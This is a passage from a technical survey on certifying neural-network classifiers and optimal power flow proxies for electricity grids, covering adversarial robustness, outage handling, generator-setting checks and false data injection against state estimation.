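| 162 buses, AC, N-1 with uncertain wind and load | 1,112 of 4,260 (26%) | 609 of 13,944 (4.4%) | 90.5% |

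The 14-bus network looks conservative rather than accurate. It misclassified three of the 15 safe states as unsafe, and the adversarial examples show that small input changes could make it misclassify at least three of the other 12. Its record on unsafe states is good, with no errors in 1,485 random cases, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.2%.

The last row is the closest to real operation and has by far the worst results. The network has 29 inputs, including generator voltages, three wind farms and three loads that can each vary by 50%. Secure states are so rare that random sampling over the full range of inputs failed to find them, so the researchers first had to prove most of that range insecure, which left 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its volume to sample. About one in six of the network's "safe" answers on the test set was wrong. The network misclassified 9.5% of test states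 even with unaltered inputs. Changing the inputs by 0.1% produced adversarial examples for a further 4.2% of test states, and that share rose to 31.6% with a change of 1%. Much of the sampling concentrated on states near the security boundary, where operators most need help, so they would probably see lower error rates on ordinary days.

### Keeping generators in step after a fault

Verification has become much faster since that study. Chevalier and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on a network with 1,000 ReLU units for a 300-bus grid, letting every load vary by up to 25%. α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds to finish a proof that Gurobi had not completed in an hour. However, the network recommends generator settings instead of classifying states, and the N-1 part of the work used only four buses.

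Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, applied the same verifier to a stability classifier for a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid, with 206 loads, 51 conventional generators and 9 renewable plants. Transient stability means that the generators stay in step with each other after a large disturbance such as a short circuit. Simulating the seconds after a fault takes several to tens of seconds of computing, while a neural network needs less than 0.01 seconds. The network predicts this index:

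$$\text{TSI} = 100 \times \frac{360^\circ - \delta^{\max}}{360^\circ + \delta^{\max}}$$

where $\delta^{\max}$ is the largest angle that opens up between any two generators during the simulation. An index below zero means that two generators have drifted more than a full turn apart.

Su and Zhao took 1,000 random states and let all generation and load vary by up to 5%. An attack changed the classifier's answer in 63.4% of cases, the verifier proved that the answer stays the same in 36.2%, and 0.4% remained undecided. With variations of up to 10%, the attack succeeded for almost every state. Certification is difficult because random states are often close to the stability boundary. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since the average check took 0.2 seconds.

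A random state may have no useful certificate, but an operator can choose a better one. Su and Zhao built a loop that does this:

1. An optimiser finds the cheapest dispatch whose predicted index is at least some margin $\lambda$.
2. The verifier checks whether the classifier answers "stable" for every state in a box around that dispatch.
3. If the check fails, the software raises $\lambda$ and repeats. If it succeeds, the software lowers $\lambda$ to look for a cheaper dispatch that still passes.

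The box allowed errors of 20% in renewable output, 8% in conventional generation and 10% in load. Without certification, the cheapest dispatch cost $19,035.60 and had a predicted index of 61.3, far above zero. The generators still lost step in two of a few hundred random simulations inside the box, so this dispatch was not safe against errors of that size. After seven rounds, the loop settled on a dispatch with an index of 63.3, which corresponds to a largest angle of 81 degrees instead of 86. The new dispatch moved 25.5 MW from one generator to another and cost $22.20, or 0.12%, more.

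This is the most encouraging cost figure for a certified security judgement, but it comes from one operating condition on a test grid. On a heavily loaded grid with little spare capacity, the cost could be far higher, or no dispatch might pass. The proof also covers only the classifier, which is 99.15% accurate. A second network predicts the index, and its average error of 1.9 points is almost as large as the 2.0 points by which the loop raised the index. Su and Zhao simulated many states inside the final box and found all of them stable. This supports the result but does not prove it, because even 300 random simulations with no failure would be consistent with 1% of the box being unstable.

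The certificate covers only stability. In one round, with $\lambda$ set to 67.5, the optimiser could not find a dispatch that satisfied all the grid's other constraints, yet the verifier correctly certified its unfinished, unusable answer as stable.

### When a line is out of service

Operators regularly take lines out for maintenance, but these classifiers have no input for which lines are in service. Suppose the city in the three-bus grid draws 450 MW. A classifier that has learned the 500 MW threshold outputs "safe", and this output provably stays the same for any error of up to 10% in the demand reading. But if line B–C is out for maintenance, A–C is the only line into the city, and losing it would cause a blackout. The correct answer is then "unsafe" at any demand, even though the certificate still holds.

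Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, measured how much accuracy networks lose in this situation by disconnecting one random line from 14-bus and 118-bus grids. They tested three pretrained networks and two that they trained themselves, all of which had learned only from the intact grids. The mean squared error in the line currents rose by a factor of 8 to 70, so a typical error became about three to eight times as large. The network with the lowest error on the intact 118-bus grid had the second-highest error after an outage. These networks calculate power flow rather than classify grid states as safe or unsafe, but a classifier trained only on intact grids may well have the same weakness.

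Training on outages, with a missing line in about 10% of the training cases, cut the best 14-bus network's average error after an outage from 1.47 to 0.08, close to its original 0.05 on the intact grid. This average does not bound the error for any particular outage.

Graph neural networks seem better suited to a changing grid because they take its layout as an input. Each layer passes information between buses connected by a line. VeriVITAL's *Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the group behind the verifier NNV, includes a 24-bus classifier for cascading failures, in which one outage overloads other components and causes more outages. With a perturbation size of 0.005, NNV proved that the classifier's answer would stay the same in 99 of 100 cases, while the verifier CORA proved this in 86. The group's other tests also allowed 1% errors in line parameters, which reduced the share of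 cases proved by at most 0.2%. Training data for such classifiers can come from *PowerGraph* (2024), a public collection of simulated cascades on three test grids and a model of the UK transmission system.

These proofs still assume a fixed grid layout. VeriVITAL's tutorial *Graph Neural Network Reachability* defines the certificate so that bus readings and line parameters may vary but the list of connections may not. A proof can therefore cover a 1% error in a line's impedance, but not the loss of the line. The tutorial also warns that NNV's version of one layer type may differ slightly from the version in common training software, so users have to check that the proof applies to the network they are using. Tumlin and colleagues describe their 24-bus tests of graph networks, which used ten grid states for each type of network, as a demonstration of feasibility.

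Some verifiers let connections change. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, prove that a graph network's answer stays the same when someone adds or deletes a limited number of connections. Their method is intended for uses such as fraud detection, where a few false links should not change the answer. On a grid, losing a line can change the correct answer, so a proof that the answer stays the same could certify the mistake in the example above. A grid certificate would have to compare the graph network's answer for each layout with the physics of that layout.

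Doing this for every layout takes a lot of computation, because a grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 layouts with one line out and 499,500 with two. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses the same networks for grids of different sizes and layouts, to avoid training separately for each. It formally verifies the networks on small grids but only tests them on medium-sized ones, where formal proof is too slow. The paper argues that success on enough small and medium grids makes a guarantee for the medium ones "almost assured". This is a reasonable basis for expecting the method to work, but an unchecked layout could still be an exception. Standard tests may also miss such an exception, since Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues find in *SafePowerGraph* that existing benchmarks for graph networks on grids overlook safety constraints and realistic failures.

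## Certifying recommended generator settings

An OPF proxy imitates an optimal power flow solver, so it outputs recommended generator settings. Engineers can certify these settings in two ways. They can verify the proxy once, before anyone uses it, for every input it might receive. Or they can leave the proxy unverified and check each recommendation as it arrives against every error in the uncertainty set. The second method requires repeating a calculation for each recommendation, but it works for any AI, including language models that are far too large to verify. Both methods cover only a single decision.

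### Checking one recommendation

In the DC model, an engineer can do this check by hand. Suppose a recommendation puts 88 MW on a line with a limit of 100 MW, provided that three load forecasts are exactly right. One extra megawatt at the first load raises the line's flow by 0.5 MW, one at the second raises it by 0.3 MW, and one at the third lowers it by 0.2 MW. These numbers are the line's sensitivities. If the forecasts may be wrong by up to 10, 10 and 5 MW, the flow is highest when the first two loads are as far above forecast as possible and the third is as far below:

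$$88 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 97 \text{ MW}$$

The recommendation passes. With errors twice as large, the worst case is 106 MW and it fails. In general, for a nominal flow $f_0$, sensitivities $s_i$ and maximum errors $e_i$, the worst case is

$$f_{\max} = f_0 + \sum_i |s_i|\, e_i$$

An ellipsoid with the same doubled limit for each load gives a worst case of 99.8 MW, which just passes.

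The sensitivities depend on which generators respond when a load differs from its forecast. *Robust AC Optimal Power Flow with Robust Convex Restriction* (Lee, Turitsyn and colleagues, 2020) has all generators share the difference in fixed proportions. The check must then cover the generators' limits too. In the example, the three loads together may be 25 MW above forecast. If two stations share this equally, each needs 12.5 MW of spare capacity, so a recommendation that runs one of them at full output fails the check even though the line passes.

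A full check repeats the sum for every line, in both directions, and for every possible outage. With 1,000 lines, 1,000 outages and 1,000 uncertain loads, this takes a few billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies similar interval arithmetic to the dispatch problem itself, to rule out sets of inputs when every input in the set either breaks a limit or costs more than it is worth.

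### Any model can supply the recommendation

In some research, language models already produce recommendations in a form that other software can check. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose which lines to open while a utility has cut power to prevent wildfires. The model must write its proposals in a fixed grammar that grid-analysis tools can read. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) puts a "verification gate" between the model and the operator. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control under AC Power-Flow Constraints Using Generative Learning* (2026), a generative model proposes many dispatches, and the software checks each one with an AC power flow calculation and picks the cheapest that passes.

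A power flow check of recommended generator settings covers one state at a time, so its accuracy depends on the data it uses. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured the effect of wrong data on a DC check for a 14-bus grid. When the true loads differed from the readings by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When every line's true rating was 20% below the rating in the grid model, it accepted 30.09%. Load errors partly cancel each other, but the rating errors were all in the same direction.

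Including these errors in the uncertainty set would close the gap but make the check stricter. If the rating of the line in the example might be 20% lower than the database value, the check has to use a limit of 80 MW, and the 88 MW recommendation fails even with perfect forecasts.

A check on each recommendation can also cover its cost. In the three-bus grid, every dispatch that supplies 900 MW and keeps line A–C within 500 MW satisfies

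$$40A + 70B = 100(A + B) - 90\left(\tfrac{2}{3}A + \tfrac{1}{3}B\right) \ge 100 \times 900 - 90 \times 500 = 45{,}000$$

so no acceptable dispatch costs less than €45,000 an hour. If a proxy recommends 592 MW from A and 308 MW from B, at €45,240, the operator knows that this is within 0.6% of the optimum without having to compute the optimum.

The numbers 100 and 90 in this proof are prices, one for energy and one for space on the line. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, train a second network to predict such prices. Inaccurate prices give a lower but still valid floor. If the gap between the recommendation's cost and the floor is too large, a conventional solver is used instead. On a 9,241-bus model of the European grid, this combination was up to 925 times faster than a conventional solver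 while guaranteeing costs within 1% of the optimum.

Klamkin and colleagues' certificate assumes the demand figures are exact. It also treats line limits as soft, adding a large penalty to the cost for each overload, so settings that cause a small enough overload can still fall within the 1% tolerance.

Klamkin and colleagues argue that verifying a proxy in advance is too pessimistic, because its worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than its average. They argue that a check can instead catch the rare bad answers as they occur. This is a good argument if the solver can take over in time. But the speed-up is an average, and unusual conditions could send many cases to the solver at once.

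### What the AC equations make harder

The worst-case formula works because DC flows are linear in the loads. With the AC equations, the worst case may lie anywhere in the uncertainty set, not only at a corner. Lee and colleagues show a 9-bus grid in which two voltage limits cut holes in the region of acceptable dispatches, so a set can have safe corners and unsafe states between them. The AC equations may also have no solution for some loads, in which case the grid has no steady state. An AC certificate must therefore prove that, for every error, a solution exists and respects the limits.

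A single line shows how such a proof can work. Suppose the line carries 1,000 sin *θ* MW, where *θ* is the angle between its ends. The recommendation sends 500 MW, so *θ* is 30 degrees, but the actual power $p$ may be anywhere from 450 to 550 MW. Consider the rule

$$\theta \;\to\; \theta + \frac{p/1000 - \sin\theta}{\cos 30^\circ}$$

with angles in radians. An angle that the rule leaves unchanged must satisfy $p = 1000 \sin\theta$, so it solves the power flow. For every $p$ in the range and every *θ* from 26 to 34 degrees, the rule gives a result between 26.6 and 33.5 degrees. It never leaves the interval it started from. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that it leaves at least one angle in the interval unchanged. A solution therefore exists for every error, at an angle of no more than 34 degrees. If the limit is 35 degrees, the recommendation passes. If $p$ could reach 1,050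 MW, no solution would exist for the highest values, and no interval would pass this test.

Lee and colleagues apply the test to all the voltages and angles of a grid at once, and search for the cheapest dispatch that passes. The test is conservative, meaning it can reject a safe dispatch, because it must use bounds on the curved functions to cover all states at once. *Constructing Convex Inner Approximations of Steady-State Security Regions* (2017) describes an earlier certificate for a given operating point, which also avoids linear approximations of the power flow.

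### Certifying a proxy for every load pattern

The first guarantees for OPF proxies covered only the DC model. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained proxies for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. They then used mixed-integer programming to find the exact worst case when each load can vary between 60 and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, while the true worst case was 510.8 MW. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no load pattern in this range would lead to an overloaded line.

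The worst cases occurred at the edges of the load range, so training the proxy on a wider range than it will be used on helps a lot. On three of the grids, moving each edge inwards by eight percentage points cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original value.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, by Giraud and colleagues, extends these guarantees to AC-OPF on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with loads between 60 and 100% of nominal. It compares two proxy designs. The first predicts the power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional power flow calculation then finds the state of the rest of the grid. Because this calculation repeats until it converges, the verifier cannot analyze it and can certify only the generators' own limits. The second predicts the voltage at every bus, then uses fixed formulas to compute line flows and generator outputs, which the verifier can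 bound.

Ordinary training penalises violations only at the 40,000 sampled load patterns. Giraud and colleagues also penalise the worst case over the whole range of loads. During training, CROWN, a fast form of bound propagation, computes a guaranteed upper limit on the violation at each bus, line and generator. The penalty is the average of these limits, which can be low even when one of them is high, so a single generator may still have a large violation.

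The order in which the penalties start also matters. Training makes 1,000 passes through the data, and the first 50 use no worst-case penalty. Penalties on voltages and line currents start next, and penalties on generators start after pass 300. A generator's output depends on products of voltage and current, so its bounds are much tighter once the voltages and currents have narrow ranges.

CROWN's fast version cannot handle the size of a voltage directly, because a voltage has two components and its size is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. During training the software uses a simpler upper limit:

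$$\max(|a|, |b|) + (\sqrt{2} - 1)\min(|a|, |b|)$$

For components of 4 and 3 this gives 5.24 instead of 5, and it never overestimates by more than about 8%.

After training, the full verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes the final bounds using the exact formulas. It can only determine whether a violation ever exceeds a given threshold, so the software runs a binary search. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 0.8 pu and tests 0.4. If the verifier proves that the violation never exceeds 0.4, that becomes the new ceiling and the search tests 0.2. If the verifier then finds a load pattern with a violation of 0.25, the search continues between 0.25 and 0.4. If the verifier runs out of time on a threshold, the search moves on to higher ones, and the ceiling stays at the last value proved. The search may take up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

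The table gives the results for the proxy that predicts voltages. Each cell has the largest violation in 5,000 test cases, followed by the certified ceiling, both in per unit.

| Grid | Voltage, ordinary training | Voltage, worst-case penalty | Line flow, ordinary training | Line flow, worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 / 3.44 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 10.96 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
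| 118 buses | 0.03 / 1.32 | 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 8.25 | 0.04 / 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 / 2.73 | 0.08 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 5.28 | 0.36 / 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 / 53.0 | 0.05 / 0.35 | 0.09 / 38.33 | 0.08 / 2.12 |

The certified voltage violation fell from 53.0 to 0.35 pu on the 793-bus grid, and line-flow violations fell to zero on the 57-bus grid. The new penalty increased training time on the largest grid from 20 to 28 hours. The proxy's costs stayed within about 1% of the conventional solver's.

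### How much these bounds are worth

A voltage violation of 0.35 pu is too large for any operator to accept. If the upper limit is 1.05 pu, the certificate allows a 400 kV bus to reach 560 kV.

Each bound overstates the true worst case because the proof is loose. For the 793-bus proxy trained with the new penalty, the true worst case lies between 0.05 pu, which occurred in testing, and 0.35 pu. For the proxy with ordinary training, it lies between 0.01 and 53.0 pu. The fall in the bound from 53.0 to 0.35 pu therefore shows that the new training made the proxy much easier to analyse, but not necessarily safer. In the tests, its largest voltage violation was higher than with ordinary training.

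Giraud and colleagues found more evidence that the bounds were loose when they shrank the load range towards a single point, with every load at 80% of nominal. Even for very small ranges, the certified violations of the voltage-predicting proxy stayed large, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear formulas and the limited computing time.

The certificate also assumes that the grid will have the voltages the proxy predicts. The load these voltages imply at each bus generally differs from the real load. On the 793-bus grid, the new penalty reduced the per-bus match from 89.5 to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0% for reactive power. Total active load still matched to within 1.3%, because errors at different buses cancel.

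The proof that no line on the 57-bus grid exceeds its limit applies only to predicted flows. When an operator sends the recommended settings to the power stations, the real loads will make the flows differ from the predicted ones. The active loads on that grid match to 98.4% bus by bus, so the real flows are probably close, but the certificate does not bound the difference. Very short lines are the most sensitive to voltage errors. On a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

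The proxy that predicts generator settings doesn't have this problem, because the power flow calculation uses the real loads. On the largest grid, it is 140 times faster than a conventional solver, compared with 60,000 times for the voltage-predicting proxy. A 140-fold speedup may well be enough for a control room, and it would leave time to check each recommendation.

### Clamping and the power balance

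The certified violations are largest for generators, reaching 4.66 pu of active power on the 793-bus grid, or 466 MW on a base of 100 MW. Giraud and colleagues argue that operators control generator outputs, so software can clamp them, cutting any excessive setting back to the generator's limit. But clamping also removes power that the rest of the dispatch needs.

Suppose station B in the three-bus grid can currently produce only 280 MW, and the city has a 50 MW backup plant. A proxy recommends 590 MW from A and 310 MW from B, which would put 497 MW on line A–C. Capping B at 280 MW leaves the city 30 MW short. If A makes up the difference, the line carries 507 MW and exceeds its limit. If the backup plant makes up the difference, the line carries 487 MW. A certificate for the original recommendation does not apply to either of these adjusted settings.

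The 2020 results suggest this is a common problem. In these DC-OPF proxies, the neural network does not set the output of the slack unit, the generator that absorbs any remaining imbalance. Of the 35 proxies that Venzke and colleagues trained, 18 had their worst generator violation at the slack unit, and 24 had their worst line overload on a line connected directly to it. Clamping the slack unit's output leaves an imbalance that no generator is assigned to cover.

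Clamping therefore needs a second step to restore the balance, then a new check of the lines. If the second step is a fixed formula, engineers can build it into the proxy and verify the two together.

### Building the limits into the proxy

*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023) adds such a formula as the network's last layers. When the predicted outputs $p_i$ add up to less than the demand $D$, the repair layer raises every generator by the same share of its remaining capacity:

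$$\tilde p_i = p_i + \eta\,(\bar p_i - p_i), \qquad \eta = \frac{D - \sum_i p_i}{\sum_i (\bar p_i - p_i)}$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the generator's maximum. When the outputs add up to too much, a matching formula lowers them towards their minimums, and another layer secures the required reserves. *Real-Time Risk Analysis with Optimization Proxies* (2023) states that the repaired dispatch is feasible if and only if the dispatch problem has a feasible solution. *Optimization Learning* (2025) gives the same guarantee for the balance and reserve layers together.

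A "feasible" setting here can still exceed line limits. After the clamp in the example, A has 160 MW of unused capacity, the backup plant has 50 MW and B has none, so $\eta$ is 30/210, or one-seventh. To cover the 30 MW shortfall, A rises by about 23 MW and the backup plant by about 7 MW. The result meets demand and every generator limit, but it overloads line A–C, which carries 502 MW.

A projection layer can enforce the line limits by replacing the network's output with the nearest point that satisfies every constraint, as in *Pinet* (2025). This works well for DC-OPF because the problem is convex. AC-OPF is nonconvex, and each way of handling that has its own weakness.

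DC3, a widely used design, first solves for the variables that the power flow equations determine, then takes a finite number of small steps to reduce any remaining violations of limits. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) describes its solutions as near-optimal and feasible, while *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies* states that its output may still violate limits. Both can be right, because the steps often suffice in tests but are not guaranteed to remove every violation.

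*Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) also corrects the output in repeated steps, on a 118-bus grid with 372 line-flow limits. It needed more than 100 steps to reach an acceptable point when the calculation included all 372 limits. It needed fewer when the calculation included only the limits that were close to binding, which averaged about 21 at one setting.

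*GridSFM* (2026), a large pretrained model for AC optimal power flow, passes its generator settings to a power flow calculation of up to 40 steps. The calculation stops when the power imbalance at every bus is below 0.00001 pu, or 1 kW on a base of 100 MW. The result then satisfies the power flow equations almost exactly. It can still violate limits on line flows and load-bus voltages, because the calculation solves for these quantities without constraining them.

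*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) pulls an unacceptable output back towards a point known to be safe:

$$\tilde f = f_{\text{safe}} + \kappa\,(f_{\text{network}} - f_{\text{safe}}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

In the three-bus grid, with B fully available, a safe point might be 560 MW from A and 340 MW from B. If the network recommends 620 and 280 MW, the line is overloaded. The software tests $\kappa = 0.5$, which passes, then 0.75, which fails, and keeps halving the interval. It converges on two-thirds, which gives 600 and 300 MW, the cheapest acceptable dispatch. With more generators, the result would usually cost somewhat more than the optimum. The method needs a safe point for every load pattern. To compute one quickly, it uses a simplified, deliberately cautious model of power flow in local distribution grids, so the method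 doesn't carry over directly to transmission grids.

All these layers enforce the limits for the measured loads, so the true flows can still exceed the limits if the readings are wrong. In the DC model, a simple remedy is to tighten the limits. The errors in the 88 MW example can add at most 9 MW to the line's flow, so if a projection layer holds the nominal flow to 91 MW, every recommendation passes the worst-case check for that line. If the errors doubled, the layer would have to hold the flow to 82 MW, and for some load patterns no dispatch might satisfy all the tightened limits.

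### Searching for inputs that break the calculation

Checking each recommendation requires a power flow calculation. A neural network can do this quickly too, but using one here would undermine the guarantee. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for inputs that make such a network fail. The network calculates the grid's state from the generators' settings and the loads. It has 7.5 million parameters and was trained on 48,600 solved cases on a 14-bus grid.

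Parker kept the loads fixed and varied only the generators' power and voltage settings within their normal limits. The network's errors reached 3.7 pu in reactive power and 0.08 pu in voltage. Parker also looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94 pu) at a bus where the true voltage was 0.90 pu or lower. In one case, changing one generator's voltage setting by 0.04 pu was enough, and most successful attacks changed no more than two settings.

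The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. The other 26 are inconclusive because the solver looks only for local solutions. For the same reason, the 0.08 pu error is not an upper bound. Parker expects worse errors if the loads can vary as well.

### When no dispatch would work

Sometimes a recommendation fails because no acceptable dispatch exists. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, look for the smallest change in the loads that causes this. They bound its size from above with an "attack" that finds a change leaving no acceptable dispatch, and from below with a "defence" that proves changes below a certain size are harmless.

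In the three-bus grid, suppose that every line has a limit of 500 MW and that station B can produce 500 MW. All the city's power arrives over lines A–C and B–C, so no dispatch can supply more than 1,000 MW. At a demand of 900 MW, any increase above 100 MW is a successful attack. For the defence, let both stations start at 450 MW and share any increase equally. Each line into the city then carries 450 MW plus half the increase, and stays within its limit for increases of up to 100 MW. The attack and the defence give the same limit, so 100 MW is exact. A poorer defence, in which A covers the whole increase, would prove only that increases of up to 75 MW are safe.

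On larger grids, the attack uses a weighted sum of the limits that produces a contradiction, as adding the two line limits did here. The defence optimises the starting dispatch and a linear rule for how each generator responds to each load. On six grids of 5 to 60 buses, the attack and defence gave answers within 1% of each other in less than half a second. After 30 minutes, a commercial solver working on the attack alone could not rule out arbitrarily small attacks on five of those grids.

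The smallest attack on the 57-bus grid has a size of 0.23 pu (23 MW on a 100 MW base), measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The grid's nominal load is about 1,250 MW. The attack slightly raises some loads and lowers others across many points in the grid, so an operator watching total demand would hardly notice it. On the 118-bus grid, the smallest known attack is 76 MW and the best defence covers 64 MW, so the exact minimum is still unknown. Chevalier and Wheeler do not expect the method to scale to grids with many thousands of buses, and it does not yet cover the AC equations.

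These distances limit what any certificate can achieve. If an uncertainty set contains a load pattern that no dispatch can serve, no proxy can be certified for the whole set, however well its developers train it. The limit is usually tighter for a fixed recommendation, because the defence can choose a new dispatch after each change in the loads, while settings an operator has already sent out must work for every change with only the automatic balancing response to adjust them.

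## Falsified measurements that pass the grid's own checks

Every check on a recommended setting starts from a set of loads and flows, which control rooms get from state estimation. The estimator's built-in check detects most faulty meters but can miss a coordinated set of false readings.

### Fitting a state to the readings

The state of a grid is the voltage and phase angle at every bus. Suppose meter $i$ reads $z_i$, would read $h_i(x)$ if the state were $x$, and has a typical error of $\sigma_i$. Weighted least-squares estimation picks the state with the smallest total misfit:

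$$J = \min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives accurate meters more influence, so a meter with half the typical error counts four times as much. The residuals are the differences between the readings and the values implied by the fitted state. They are informative because a grid usually has two or three readings for every unknown.

For example, three equally accurate meters might measure the same quantity and read 101, 99 and 100. The best fit is their average, 100, which leaves residuals of 1, −1 and 0. If the typical error is 1, $J$ is 2. The residual test compares $J$ with a threshold that it rarely exceeds under ordinary noise. With three meters and one unknown, Gaussian noise alone pushes $J$ above 5.99 in 5% of cases, so these readings pass at that threshold.

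If the third meter fails and reads 120, the average rises to 106.7 and $J$ to 269, which sets off the alarm. The software then usually discards the reading with the largest residual, here the faulty one, and fits the state again.

This second step can discard a correct reading. If two meters read 120 and a third reads the true value of 100, the average is 113.3, and the accurate meter has the largest residual. The software discards its reading and reports 120.

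Operators depend heavily on the state estimate. During the North American blackout of August 2003, a failed state estimator helped leave them without a real-time diagnosis, according to *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (Jin, Lavaei and colleagues, 2019). No attacker was involved in that failure.

### Changes that match a possible state

If someone adds 20 to all three readings, they become 121, 119 and 120. The estimate is now 120, but the residuals are still 1, −1 and 0, and $J$ is still 2. The test passes because it measures only how well the readings agree with each other.

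Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that the same thing can happen on a whole grid. False data injection means altering measurements so that the estimated state is wrong. If the alterations equal the difference between what the meters would show in two possible grid states, the estimate moves from one state to the other and every residual stays the same. The falsified readings then pass the test whenever the original ones would have. Liu, Ning and Reiter stress that the attack is demanding, because the attacker has to know the grid's configuration and control the right meters.

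Their proof uses the linear DC model, but the principle also holds for AC grids. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated a full AC estimator on a 14-bus grid and shifted one bus's estimated angle by 4 degrees. The average $J$ was 43.6 both with and without the falsification. On a line that carries 1,000 sin *θ* MW, a 4-degree error changes the estimated flow by up to 70 MW.

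Keeping the grid model secret does not remove this weakness. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the test geometrically. The readings that possible states can produce form a surface in the much larger space of all conceivable readings, and $J$ is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface. Readings close to the surface pass, regardless of who produced them or what that person knew. The same limit applies to newer detectors that learn the surface from past data and raise an alarm when a reading lies far from it.

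In the three-bus grid, A produces 750 MW, B produces 150 MW and line A–C carries 550 MW against a limit of 500. Suppose the meters instead report the state after redispatch, with 600 MW from A, 300 MW from B and 500 MW on the line. These numbers satisfy every power flow equation. The operator sees a line at its limit and does nothing, so the line stays 10% overloaded. Station A's true output is 25% above its reading, so a certificate that allows for errors of up to 2% does not cover this case.

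### How large, or how many

An uncertainty set can limit falsification in two quite different ways. If $a_i$ is the change to reading $i$, a box limits the size of every change, while a sparse set limits only the number of changed readings:

$$\#\{i : a_i \ne 0\} \le k$$

With 1,000 readings, a certificate that allows each one to be off by up to 2% covers an attacker who alters all of them by 2%, but not one who alters a single reading by 20%. A certificate that allows one reading to take any value covers the second attacker but not the first, and it doesn't allow for ordinary noise in the other 999 readings. A realistic set of allowed errors needs to limit both the size of the noise in every reading and the number of readings that can be falsified.

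Falsifications that hide an overload are typically large and coordinated, but not always. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, point out that changes about as small as meter noise can greatly shift a part of the estimated state if the readings barely respond to it. For example, if the relevant readings change by only 0.05 for each unit of a state variable, coordinated changes of 0.05 shift the estimate by a full unit.

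A deterministic certificate over raw readings covers such small changes. Many models instead take the estimated state as input, so their uncertainty set must include the magnified error.

### Recovering from a few false readings

An estimator with three meters of the same quantity can tolerate one false reading by taking the median. The median of 101, 99 and 120 is 101, and it would still be 101 if the third meter read 1,000. If two meters are falsified to match, the third reading still differs from them and can trigger an alarm, but nobody can tell from the readings alone which side is correct. If all three are falsified to match, comparing them can't detect the falsification.

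In the general case without noise, an estimator can recover the state despite any $k$ false readings only if every two possible states differ in at least $2k + 1$ readings. If two states differ in only $2k$ readings, an attacker can change half of them and leave a set that fits both states equally well.

In Liu, Ning and Reiter's simulations of a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases change a chosen state variable by altering only 10 meters. Some pairs of grid states therefore produce readings that differ at only ten meters. If five of those ten readings are false, no method can determine which state is real, and if all ten are false, the readings pass the residual test.

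Even when recovery is possible in principle, checking every set of suspects takes too long. There are about 66 billion ways to choose 4 of 1,122 meters. Jin and colleagues avoid this search with convex optimisation, which finds the best solution without trying combinations. Their estimator treats the readings $y$ as

$$y = Ax + w + b$$

where $A$ describes the meters, $w$ is small noise on every reading and $b$ is bad data, which is zero for most readings. It looks for the state and the bad data at the same time, by minimising

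$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - (Ax)_i - b_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |b_i|$$

The second term penalizes each correction, so the estimator treats small misfits as noise and only large ones as bad data. With $\lambda = 2$ and readings of 101, 99 and 120, the estimate is 101 and the third meter's correction is 17. The software then drops that meter and refits the other two, which gives 100.

AC power flow is not linear in the voltages, so Jin and colleagues instead solve for the square of each bus's voltage and the product of the voltages at the two ends of each line. Flows and injections are linear in these quantities. This approach treats the products as independent of the voltages, which they are not. A stronger version of the estimator restores part of the connection by adding second-order cone constraints, which, for instance, keep a product from being larger than the two voltages allow.

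The proof that the estimator finds the true state depends on a number $\rho$, which compares how strongly the false readings can pull on the estimate with how firmly the honest ones hold it. For $m$ equally accurate meters of one quantity, $k$ of them false,

$$\rho = \frac{k}{m - k}$$

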